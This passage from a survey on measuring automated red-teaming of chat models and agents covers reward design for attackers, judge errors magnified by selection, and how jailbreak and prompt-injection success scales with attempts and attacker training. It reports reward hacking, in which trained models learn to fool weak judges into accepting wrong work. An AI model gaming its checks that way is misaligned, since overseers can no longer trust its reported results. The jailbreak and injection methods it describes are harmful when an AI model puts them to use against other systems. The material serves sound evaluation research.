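A classifier can score the attacker's prompt, the target's reply, or both. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which attacks chat models, tried all three as rewards, with Llama Guard as the classifier. Rewarding the prompt alone worked best, with 82.0% success on Qwen-8B in up to 20 attempts, and took the least computation. This is surprising, because a prompt can look dangerous and still get a refusal. Rewarding the prompt alone probably works only on targets that answer many dangerous-looking prompts. On a stricter model, it could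 favour prompts that the model refuses.

A language model judge can follow context that a classifier would miss, but the trajectory it reads often contains the attacker's own text. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that adversarial text can manipulate such judges when they score a single answer and when they compare two. A judge's resistance depended heavily on its instructions and underlying model.

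A coverage bonus, such as AgentVigil's extra credit for breaking tasks that no earlier template had broken, works well when the check for success is reliable. It favours mistakes when the judge is unreliable, because a task that no attack can break remains "new" until the judge wrongly passes an attempt on it, and that attempt then earns the bonus. Rewards for variety can also disrupt training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term improved some attackers and made others collapse.

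### Partial credit and its price

Graded scores let a search rank its failed attempts and build on the best of them.

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures what this is worth. It trained the same attacker with three different rewards, using the same training budget, against the chat model Qwen3-8B:

| Reward | Success rate | Average turns per success |
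|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, 0 for failure | 82% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4's harm score from 0 to 10 | 88% | 2.45 |
| Score based on the target's attention | 96% | 1.71 |

The graded score added six points, and the attention-based score added another eight. But an attacker that chose its moves at random still reached 64%, so much of the success came from the set of moves available. The closest result for tool-using agents is from AutoInject, where a comparison reward raised success against GPT-5-nano on banking tasks from 25.0% to 36.6%.

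Partial credit also pays for attacks that fail. The reward in *David vs. Goliath* is

$$R = (v + c)\,m$$

where $v$ is the code's verdict, 0 or 1, and $c$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how coherent the attacker's strategy is, regardless of the outcome. The multiplier $m$ is the product of three factors that penalise quitting, refusals and gibberish. While every attack fails, the attacker mainly learns to look strategic. The gibberish factor can fall to 0.1, so a garbled attack that works, with a coherence rating of 0.2, earns 0.12. A fluent attack that fails can earn 0.9. This keeps the attacker's output readable, but it also steers the search away from strange strings that a criminal would happily use.

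CONTRA, the search over agents' configuration files, shows that a safeguard can correct the final verdict and still leave the search poorly guided. Nöther and colleagues added a safety rating because the judge had been counting actions the user had authorised as successful attacks. This flaw was easy to exploit because the simulated user grants or refuses permission according to a personality described in the User file, which the search can edit. Without the rating, the search could have succeeded by making the user more agreeable.

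The score that guides the search is the judge's rating multiplied by the logarithm of the probability, according to the judge, that the agent performed the action. Suppose the judge puts that probability at 99% but rates the run 5, or safe, because the user approved the action. The score is $5\ln 0.99 = -0.05$, just below the maximum of zero. The search won't report this configuration as a success, but it will return to it more often than to most real near misses. This helps if a small further edit would make the agent act without permission; otherwise, it wastes runs.

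T-MAP's four levels partly protect against runs that merely look busy. The top level requires tool calls in the record, so a harmful-sounding reply alone can't reach it. When two trajectories have the same level, the judge's instructions favour completed critical steps over more calls. But the program cuts long tool outputs to 2,000 characters before the judge reads them, so the judge can miss later evidence.

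### How selection magnifies mistakes

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 100 of them (1%) succeed. The judge marks all 100 as successes, but it also wrongly marks 2% of the 9,900 failures as successes, which adds 198. It classifies about 98% of the attempts correctly, yet 198 of the 298 successes it reports, or about two thirds, are false.

If a share $\pi$ of attempts truly succeed, and the judge passes a share $t$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures, then the proportion of reported successes that are real, called the precision, is

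$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Precision falls as the target gets harder. If only 0.1% of attempts truly succeed, the same judge's reported successes are 95% false.

HarmAug-Guard, the classifier that supplied the reward for the chat attacker DialTree, wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, where half the requests are harmful, and 78.4% of the requests it flagged were harmful. On ToxicChat, it wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the harmless inputs, but just 46.7% of the inputs it flagged were harmful, because harmful inputs were much rarer (about 7% of the total, judging by these figures). Its error rates on the conversations in DialTree's training may differ from those on these benchmarks.

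A search that stops at the first reported success gives the judge many chances to be wrong about the same goal. If the judge has a 2% chance of marking each failed attempt as a success, 125 attempts at an impossible goal will produce at least one false success 92% of the time. Even if that chance is 0.1%, they will still produce one 12% of the time.

CONTRA stops in this way after at most 125 configurations, but its failed searches suggest that its judge makes few such mistakes. The search found no attack for 60.8% of the target actions. If those searches used all their runs, and every action was equally easy to misjudge, the judge's false-pass rate can't have been much above 0.4% per run. Nöther and colleagues also compared 100 positive and 100 negative verdicts with human annotations and found three errors (98.5% accuracy), so at most three of the positive verdicts were wrong. Checking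 positive verdicts separately is good practice, because selection raises the error rate most among them.

Researchers can also correct a success rate for known errors in the judge. If the judge passes a share $q$ of all attempts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true rate is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of transaction agents in commercial use, argues that developers should correct their results using measured errors instead of just reporting the errors alongside them. In the example above, $q$ is 2.98%, and the formula recovers the true 1%. But if $f$ were 2.5%, the true rate would be only 0.49%. The correction therefore requires precise error rates, measured on the kind of attempts the search produces.

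### Optimising against an imperfect judge

So far the judge's mistakes have been accidents, but an attacker that trains on the judge's scores can learn to cause them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as the "gold" standard, in place of human judgement, and trained weaker proxy models on its preferences. As they optimised answers against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. When a program generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they found that the gain in gold score roughly follows

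$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For this kind of selection, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 1.96 for 125 answers and only 2.87 for 10,000. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model.

Training the judge on more data delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The largest true gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only 40% over the 500-fold increase in data.

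*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that accuracy can keep improving as the number of candidates grows if correct answers outnumber mistakes among the very highest scores. An attacker's results can therefore remain reliable in a large search if real successes score higher than the judge's worst errors.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the effect of judge quality in mathematics, where code can check the answers. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters trained for 150 steps with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that most recent attackers use. Its reward came from the probabilities that a second model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether a solution was correct. The table gives results on 200 problems outside the training set:

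| Judge | Accepted, start | Accepted, end | Correct, start | Correct, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the model finished at 32%, so the weak judges explain the drops in accuracy but not the lack of improvement. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted often looked careful. One got every step right until it added 5, 8 and 28 and wrote 31. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less. These were small models, and nobody has run the same experiment on attackers of tool-using agents.

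In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) found that a yes-or-no reward was easier to exploit than a continuous one when they trained chat models to be safer. Both rewards came from the same commercial judge, Jev. The continuous reward was Jev's probability that a reply was harmless, and the yes-or-no reward was 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They then measured how much harm Jev confidently passed as safe, using another model, Qwen3Guard, as the reference. This fell in all 11 runs with the continuous reward, significantly in seven, and rose significantly in both runs with the yes-or-no reward. A possible reason is that the yes-or-no reward gives no credit for making a reply safer once its probability of harm is below the cutoff.

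An attacker seeks replies that the judge calls harmful, so it would exploit cases where the judge mislabels harmless replies. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies as safe, but it never confidently called a harmless reply harmful. That pattern is risky in a judge used for safety training. A red-teaming judge with the same pattern would miss some successful attacks but report few false ones, at least until the attacker found replies unlike those in the test.

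### Agreement on sampled cases

Language model judges often agree well with people about what an agent did. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators reached the same verdict on 97.0% of 100 trajectories from phone agents. Cohen's kappa was 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

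Other results are less uniform. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared two automated judges with human annotators on 128 phone-agent trajectories. One judge wrongly passed 79 individual criteria and the other 188. People also disagree about long records. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), before discussing their differences, pairs of annotators agreed in 88.4% of cases on whether the agent had succeeded. All three benchmarks cover ordinary phone tasks, in which no attacker was optimising against the judge.

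*T-MAP* tested its judge on 96 trajectories from its own search, spread evenly over the four levels. Four graduate students rated each trajectory, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the judge's. Three other language models correlated more strongly with the judge (0.89 to 0.97), so agreement between models may overstate how well their ratings match human ones.

The judge was also stricter than the students at the top of the scale. Of the cases the students considered fully realised, it rated 29.8% one level lower, which suggests that *T-MAP*'s success rates are, if anything, too low. But a correlation mainly shows whether two raters order cases alike, and agreeing on the order is fairly easy when the sample has equal numbers of refusals and complete attacks. The share of the judge's top-level verdicts that the students shared would be more informative about the reported success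 rates.

GPT-4o, a held-out judge, scored DialTree's final results, so exploiting a quirk of HarmAug-Guard helped only if GPT-4o had the same quirk. Three of the researchers rated 132 exchanges from 30 conversations, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.747. GPT-4o was also one of the target models, so in those tests it graded its own replies. A conversation counted as a success if any of its five replies received the top rating, so even a 2% false-pass rate per reply would become about 10% per conversation if the errors were independent.

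Some researchers set a minimum standard for a judge before using it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required that a judge reach a kappa of at least 0.70 and that people reject no more than 15% of its positive verdicts. Each judge had to pass on 30 development cases and on 30 more from conditions the development cases did not cover. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. People rejected 9.3% of GPT-5.1's positive verdicts, but this share would rise if the judge screened thousands of attempts with few real successes.

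### Failure on the cases that a search selects

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open chat models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and kept the replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these replies and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts and its description of the ratings support 22%.) The annotators counted compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, so the share that could do real damage may be lower still.

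The group then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, and they performed close to chance. For example, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to requests with no added attack. Another judge, JailJudge, did worst on GCG-REINFORCE, the attack that uses a judge's feedback to optimise its prompts. It scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one with a probability of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

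These results are compatible with the high agreement found elsewhere. Most failed attacks end in an obvious refusal that almost any judge can recognise, so judges do well on a random sample. Here, the first judge had already removed the easy failures and left the ambiguous cases, much as a search does before it reports its successes. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to replies filtered in this way, not to everything a model writes.

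Correcting for these errors changed the ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and tries it up to 10,000 times. It had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That correction underestimates an attack's success if the attack produces several flagged replies for one request, because only one of them has to be a real success. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, ten flagged replies would include at least one real success 92% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

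More optimisation didn't reliably make the replies more harmful, according to the human ratings. This casts doubt on the smaller differences between chat attacks described in earlier sections, where a language model often both guided the search and counted the successes. It applies less directly to AgentDojo and InjecAgent, where code checks what the agent did.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *CART*, a system that tests both chat models and agents with simulated tools. Independent reviewers largely agreed with its judges on whether a test had exposed a failure, but the judges' numerical risk scores were less stable. CART uses those scores to decide which risk categories to test next, so if a judge scores one category too severely, CART will run more tests there. Different pairings of attacker and judge led the search to different evidence. Zhang and colleagues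 caution that the number of failures found is weak evidence of how common failures are in ordinary use.

### Rescoring and rerunning successful attacks

A reported success can be false because the judge made a mistake, and a second judge can catch this. A success can also be real but hard to repeat because the agent behaved unusually on that run, and running the attack again can reveal this.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the earlier example, 298 attempts passed and 198 of them were false. A second judge with the same 2% false-positive rate but independent errors would pass only about four of the 198, so nearly all the remaining successes would be real. If it repeated half of the first judge's mistakes, 99 false successes would remain alongside the 100 real ones.

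Shared mistakes of that size are realistic. The classifier Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev confidently passed, while Lee and colleagues calculate that independent errors would have produced about three. In a later audit of ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, no language model judge caught more than one, even among frontier models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same pattern on attack outputs, where a judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17% when the other three judges were all wrong.

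It is more useful to evaluate attacks with a different kind of judge from the one used as the reward. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used a language model as the reward and the detectors in Garak, a vulnerability scanner, for evaluation. The trained attackers still outperformed the original model, so they had learned more than how to score well with one judge. In early experiments that used a single Garak detector as the reward, the attacks were usually simpler and exploited the detector more often. For tool-using agents, *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) requires code to confirm the harmful effect and the trajectory to connect that effect to the planted text. The second requirement excludes cases in which the agent would have caused the harm anyway.

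Some systems also rerun successful attacks. Part of ASPIRE's search tries to reproduce each confirmed vulnerability and tests whether it works in other settings. He and colleagues report coverage of tools and environments as well as the success rate, because an attacker can reach a high rate by exploiting one weakness repeatedly. GPT-Red bases its reward on a new run. The program discards the results of the attacker's drafts, inserts the final attack and lets the defending agent continue from there, so the attacker isn't rewarded for a draft that succeeded by luck.

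CONTRA's procedure, in contrast, returns the first configuration that passes, without running it again. CART's judge estimates how reproducible a failure is, but this is no substitute for repeating the attack. *T-MAP* ran its winning prompts five times each to test whether attacks found on GPT-5.2 worked on other models, but it counted a single success as a pass. A prompt that works 20% of the time would pass that test 67% of the time.

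Rescoring stored results costs far less than rerunning attacks. Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents to rescore 4,324 stored items with a new version of Jev. *T-MAP* counted roughly 37 prompts as successful in an average environment. Running each of them five more times would take about 185 target runs, compared with 300 for the search itself.

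## How success changes with budget and attacker capability

An attacker with a larger budget can make more attempts at each goal, hold longer conversations, try more alternatives at each step, train for longer, or use a more capable model to write the attacks. These changes cost different amounts and may have quite different effects, although papers call all of them scaling. Much of the evidence comes from chat models:

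| What grows | Most detailed evidence | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per goal | 1 to 200 attempts on agents, up to 10,000 on chat models | Agents and chat models |
| Search depth | Conversations of 1 to 7 turns | Chat models |
| Branching factor | 1 to 8 alternatives per turn | Chat models |
| Training of the attacker | Two versions of one attacker | Coding agents |
| Capability of the attacking model | 22 attacking models and 29 targets | Chat models |

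### Attempts at goals of mixed difficulty

The formula for repeated sampling, $1-(1-p)^k$, overestimates success if $p$ is an average over goals of different difficulty. The correct share of goals achieved in $k$ attempts is

$$\mathrm{ASR}@k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]$$

where the expectation averages over goals. Suppose half the goals have $p = 0.1$ and the other half $p = 0.001$, for an average of 0.0505:

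| Attempts per goal | Mixed goals | Every goal at the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

After 100 attempts, the attacker has achieved nearly all the easy goals and about 10% of the hard ones. Further attempts help only with the hard goals, so the curve flattens. Using the average $p$ for every goal hides this, because it makes the per-attempt success rate on hard goals 50 times too high.

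With a continuous range of difficulties, the curve can follow a power law. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals still unachieved after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

For any single goal, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail shrinks exponentially with $k$. The average of this chance over goals shrinks only about as fast as $1/k$, because the goals the attacker has not yet achieved are increasingly the hard ones. If very hard goals are more common than a $1/k$ decline implies, the average shrinks more slowly.

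### Best-of-N jailbreaking and later tests of its power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced the attack on chat models that tries thousands of random changes to a prompt. Success after $N$ attempts roughly followed

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

When success is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of goals not yet achieved, so this is much like the power law above. Suppose $b = 0.3$ and the success rate is 5% on the first attempt. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$, so the new success rate is the square root of the old one. Success rises from 5% to 22% at 10 attempts, 47% at 100, 69% at 1,000 and 83% at 10,000.

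The formula fitted many models, including some attacked through images or audio, and gave forecasts from a tenth of the samples. GPT-4o's success rose slightly faster than the formula predicts. The paper warns that false positives from its classifier may have affected the results at large $N$. Even a 0.1% error rate would almost certainly produce a false success in 10,000 attempts.

Later tests on chat models disagree about the law. *Babel* (2026) fitted a curve of the same form and explained it by differences between requests. It generated 7,200 altered versions of each harmful request and measured how heavily each version was obfuscated. The degree of obfuscation was roughly normally distributed, with a mean and spread that depended on the request. A model built on these distributions predicted success rates consistent with those observed.

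*Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success does not follow a clean power law. Earlier work had reported that at large $N$ the power law gives way to faster, exponential growth, but *Escaping Alignment* argues that this could result from testing a limited number of requests. The same effect appears in the two-group example, where the unachieved share falls from 18% to almost nothing between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts because only one level of difficulty is left. Any finite list of goals has a hardest one, so if every goal is achievable, the curve must eventually become exponential.

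Forecasts depend mostly on the goals the attacker knows least about. If 100 attempts at a goal have all failed, the goal may be impossible, or each attempt may have a 2% chance of success, in which case 100 straight failures would happen 13% of the time. *Escaping Alignment* describes one method that assumes success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and extrapolates from 100 samples to 1,000. With this method, the few successes on hard goals strongly influence the forecast.

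No such assumption is necessary for budgets smaller than the one tested. If an attacker has stored $M$ attempts at a goal and $s$ of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a success is

$$1 - \binom{M-s}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

If 4 of 100 attempts succeed, ten randomly chosen attempts would include at least one success 35% of the time. With $s$ successes among $M$ attempts in random order, the first success comes on average at attempt $(M+1)/(s+1)$, which here is about the 20th.

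*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses these formulas and notes that they describe an attacker's chances only if the stored attempts differ. If the attack always produces the same text and the target always gives the same reply, 100 attempts are just one attempt repeated. As a check, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. The check detects exact repetition but not an attacker that keeps rewording one strategy, as RL-Hammer did.

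### Attempts against agents

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests, give prompt injection success rates for several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates are much closer to those expected from the mixture of easy and hard goals described above.

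Gray Swan built a newer benchmark from attacks that people had submitted to public competitions, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It selected attacks that worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and the harms include stolen data and unwanted payments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks:

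| Target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, with 28 scenarios, Anthropic reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time at one attempt and 20.0% at 15. If difficulty had been uniform, the rate at 15 attempts would have been 38%. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

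These attacks were fixed in advance, so they don't show what an attacker could do by adapting to each model. To test that, Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In the coding tests, Gray Swan optimises Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against new models, with 200 attempts per scenario. For both coding and computer use, Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It reports the same two figures for attacks by professional red-teamers on browser agents, with ten attempts per scenario.

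The last column below shows how many scenarios would have been broken, on average, if all were equally hard. All the results are for models with extended reasoning and without additional safeguards:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
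| Browser, Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes were in the same scenario. In the other 13 scenarios, increasing the number of attempts from one to 200 produced no successes. A different attacker might still have broken some of them, because Shade's attempts are not a random sample of all possible attacks.

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, did much worse on computer use. VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If every computer-use attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. The two computer-use rates at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use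 tests, so each scenario probably counts for about seven percentage points.

A success rate per attempt is hard to interpret without the number of environments broken. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive Best-of-N attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. For Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded. If all environments were equally hard, the attacker would have broken about 76% of them. If every attack worked in a few environments and none worked in the rest, it would have broken only 1.4%.

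### Training the attacker for longer

Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, but still on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic tested both versions with 200 attempts per scenario. These are the results without prompt injection probes, an additional safeguard that checks tool results before the model acts on them:

| Target | Earlier Shade: attempts | Scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Scenarios |
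|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 gives the clearest comparison because it answered all of its requests itself. For the other models, a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests could pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer instead. In the tests with the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. Fable 5.1's 9.26% therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in those tests, or on the 2,826 it answered itself against the stronger attacker.

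Extra attempts would have been a poor substitute for the extra training. With a 0.3% success rate per attempt, the earlier Shade would have needed at least 770 attempts per scenario to break 36 of Sonnet 5's 40 scenarios, even if all were equally hard. They clearly were not, since it broke seven scenarios after 200 attempts per scenario, and equal difficulty would have led to 18.

Two versions are too few to establish a scaling curve, though. The card doesn't give the amount of training for either, and the stronger version also had more varied data, so the improvement could come from the extra training or from the data. Both attackers practised on the same scenarios that Anthropic used to test them, so the results don't show how well the training would carry over to new ones. Anthropic calls this setup a highly permissive threat model, since real attackers rarely know the target's exact setup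 and risk detection with every attempt.

The stronger attacker has also made one measure, the share of scenarios broken at least once, almost useless. With the probes on, its success rate per attempt against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but it still broke all 40 scenarios because it had 200 attempts at each and needed only one success. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

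### Depth, branching and group size

The clearest curves showing how success changes with the structure of a search come from DialTree, which trains a chat attacker on trees of conversations. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* varied one setting at a time, normally with two branches per turn, and tested the resulting attackers on three small open models.

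Success rose as conversations grew from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. The paper suggests that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance in a long conversation. Another possible reason is that each training update uses a group of only 32 conversations, while a full tree with two branches per turn has 32 complete conversations after five turns and 128 after seven. In the main experiments, the share of conversations with a harmful answer at a given turn rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth and then levelled off.

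Success also rose as the branching factor increased from one to two and then four. The variety of the training conversations followed a similar pattern up to that point, as measured by self-BLEU, the overlap in wording between them:

| Branching factor | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.160 |
| 8 | 0.269 |

With eight branches, the attacker began to write messages that meant much the same thing. A model eventually does this when asked for more alternatives at the same point, so the best branching factor probably depends on how varied the model's suggestions are.

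Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 conversations raised success against Mistral-7B from 71.5% to 86.5%. A group of 32 provides more varied examples to compare, but it also uses up to four times as many conversations per update, so an attacker with groups of 8 and four times as many updates might have done as well.

All three curves describe how the attacker trained, so they don't show what a larger tree would find when searching for an attack on a particular goal. They also don't apply directly to agents, where depth could mean more rewordings of an injected text, more turns from a malicious user, or more tool calls in the exploit. More tool calls usually make the attacker's task harder, as in the three-stage example earlier. *T-MAP* provides better evidence about agents by comparing methods with 300 runs each, but it doesn't vary the depth or branching factor.

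### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, the largest study of attacker capability, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target chat models with four attacks, including PAIR and TAP. For each pair, they took the most successful attack on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and used a held-out judge. Many attacking models would have refused to help because of their safety training, so the researchers first removed it by fine-tuning the models on about 1,500 harmful examples.

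They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. An attacking model's average success rose almost linearly with its score. To compare attacker and target, they converted each score $m$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$, and defined the capability gap as

$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(m_{\text{attacker}}) - \mathrm{logit}(m_{\text{target}})$$

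For each target, they fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the success rate. The median line was

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

The predicted success rate is 31% when attacker and target have equal scores. If the attacker scores 73% and the target scores 50%, the gap is about 1 and the predicted rate is 72%. If the scores are reversed, the prediction falls to 7%. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to targets from the Qwen2.5 family, and it also closely matched success rates against commercial reasoning models they had not used in the fit.

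The relationship may partly reflect safety training, because newer models tend to have both higher scores and more safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training was the reason, and they excluded these models when calculating the median line.

They also used the line to forecast the success of human attackers, whom they assigned a score of 89.8%. By this formula, a person would succeed on 11% of requests against a model that scored 95%. No humans took part in the experiment. The logit scale also magnifies small differences near the top of a test. A rise from 95% to 97% widens the gap as much as one from 50% to 63%, so a few badly written questions could change the forecast considerably.

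General ability also poorly predicts the success of a model trained specifically to attack. DialTree's small attacker succeeded on most requests against Claude 4 Sonnet, a far more capable model. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss such cases, but point out that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets.

A more capable judge, the model that scores the attempts, improved results only when the attacker had to choose one prompt to submit. In an experiment that ran PAIR with two fixed attacking models and varied the judge, success with the single highest-ranked prompt rose with the judge's capability, but success across all 25 prompts hardly changed. An attacker that can test every prompt may therefore gain more from a better attacking model than from a better judge.

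For agents, the effect of capability is less clear. Since a weak agent can look safer than it is, attack success could rise with the target's capability before it falls. Anthropic's more capable models aren't always harder to attack either. In the Opus 5 card's browser tests, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

Letting an agent reason for longer doesn't reliably protect it. Anthropic found that extended reasoning reduced attack success against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts in coding tests, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser tests.

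### Why the curves are hard to compare

Most curves for agents have only two or three points and few scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample of possible ones, Shade's 13 broken scenarios out of 40 are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 48%, and one out of 14 is compatible with a rate from about 1% to 31%. Once an attacker breaks all 40 scenarios, the total can't distinguish it from a better attacker, but the number of attempts needed for the first success in each scenario still could.

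The target may also change between measurements. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts in the July card's coding tests and 2.68% in the September card's, which included answers from a substitute model, Opus 4.8. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after the firm added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and the tests began to include the substitute model. Gray Swan also discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning. Plotting these results as a trend would make changes in the tests look like changes in Opus 5.

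Papers that leave out training runs greatly understate how many runs trained attackers need. RL-Hammer's training would add 99 runs per goal if spread over 1,000 goals, and 9,920 if spread over ten. Target runs also differ in how much computation they use, and the attacker and judge need computation too. The fairest comparison gives every method the same total computation and reports target runs separately, because a real attacker may face a limit on those.

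### Designing a proper scaling experiment

To measure the effect of one variable, a researcher would keep everything else fixed: the goals, the tools, the exact version of the target and its safeguards, the attacking model, and a held-out judge. If the target can pass requests to another model, the researcher would turn that off or report the two models' results separately. Trained attackers would also need a separate set of goals to train on.

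Each method would then run at widely spaced budgets, such as 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 target runs per goal. At every budget, repeated sampling with the same attacking model would show how much of the improvement comes from more attempts. Results for individual goals matter as much as the average, because they show whether a search achieves hard goals that sampling misses or only achieves the easy ones sooner.

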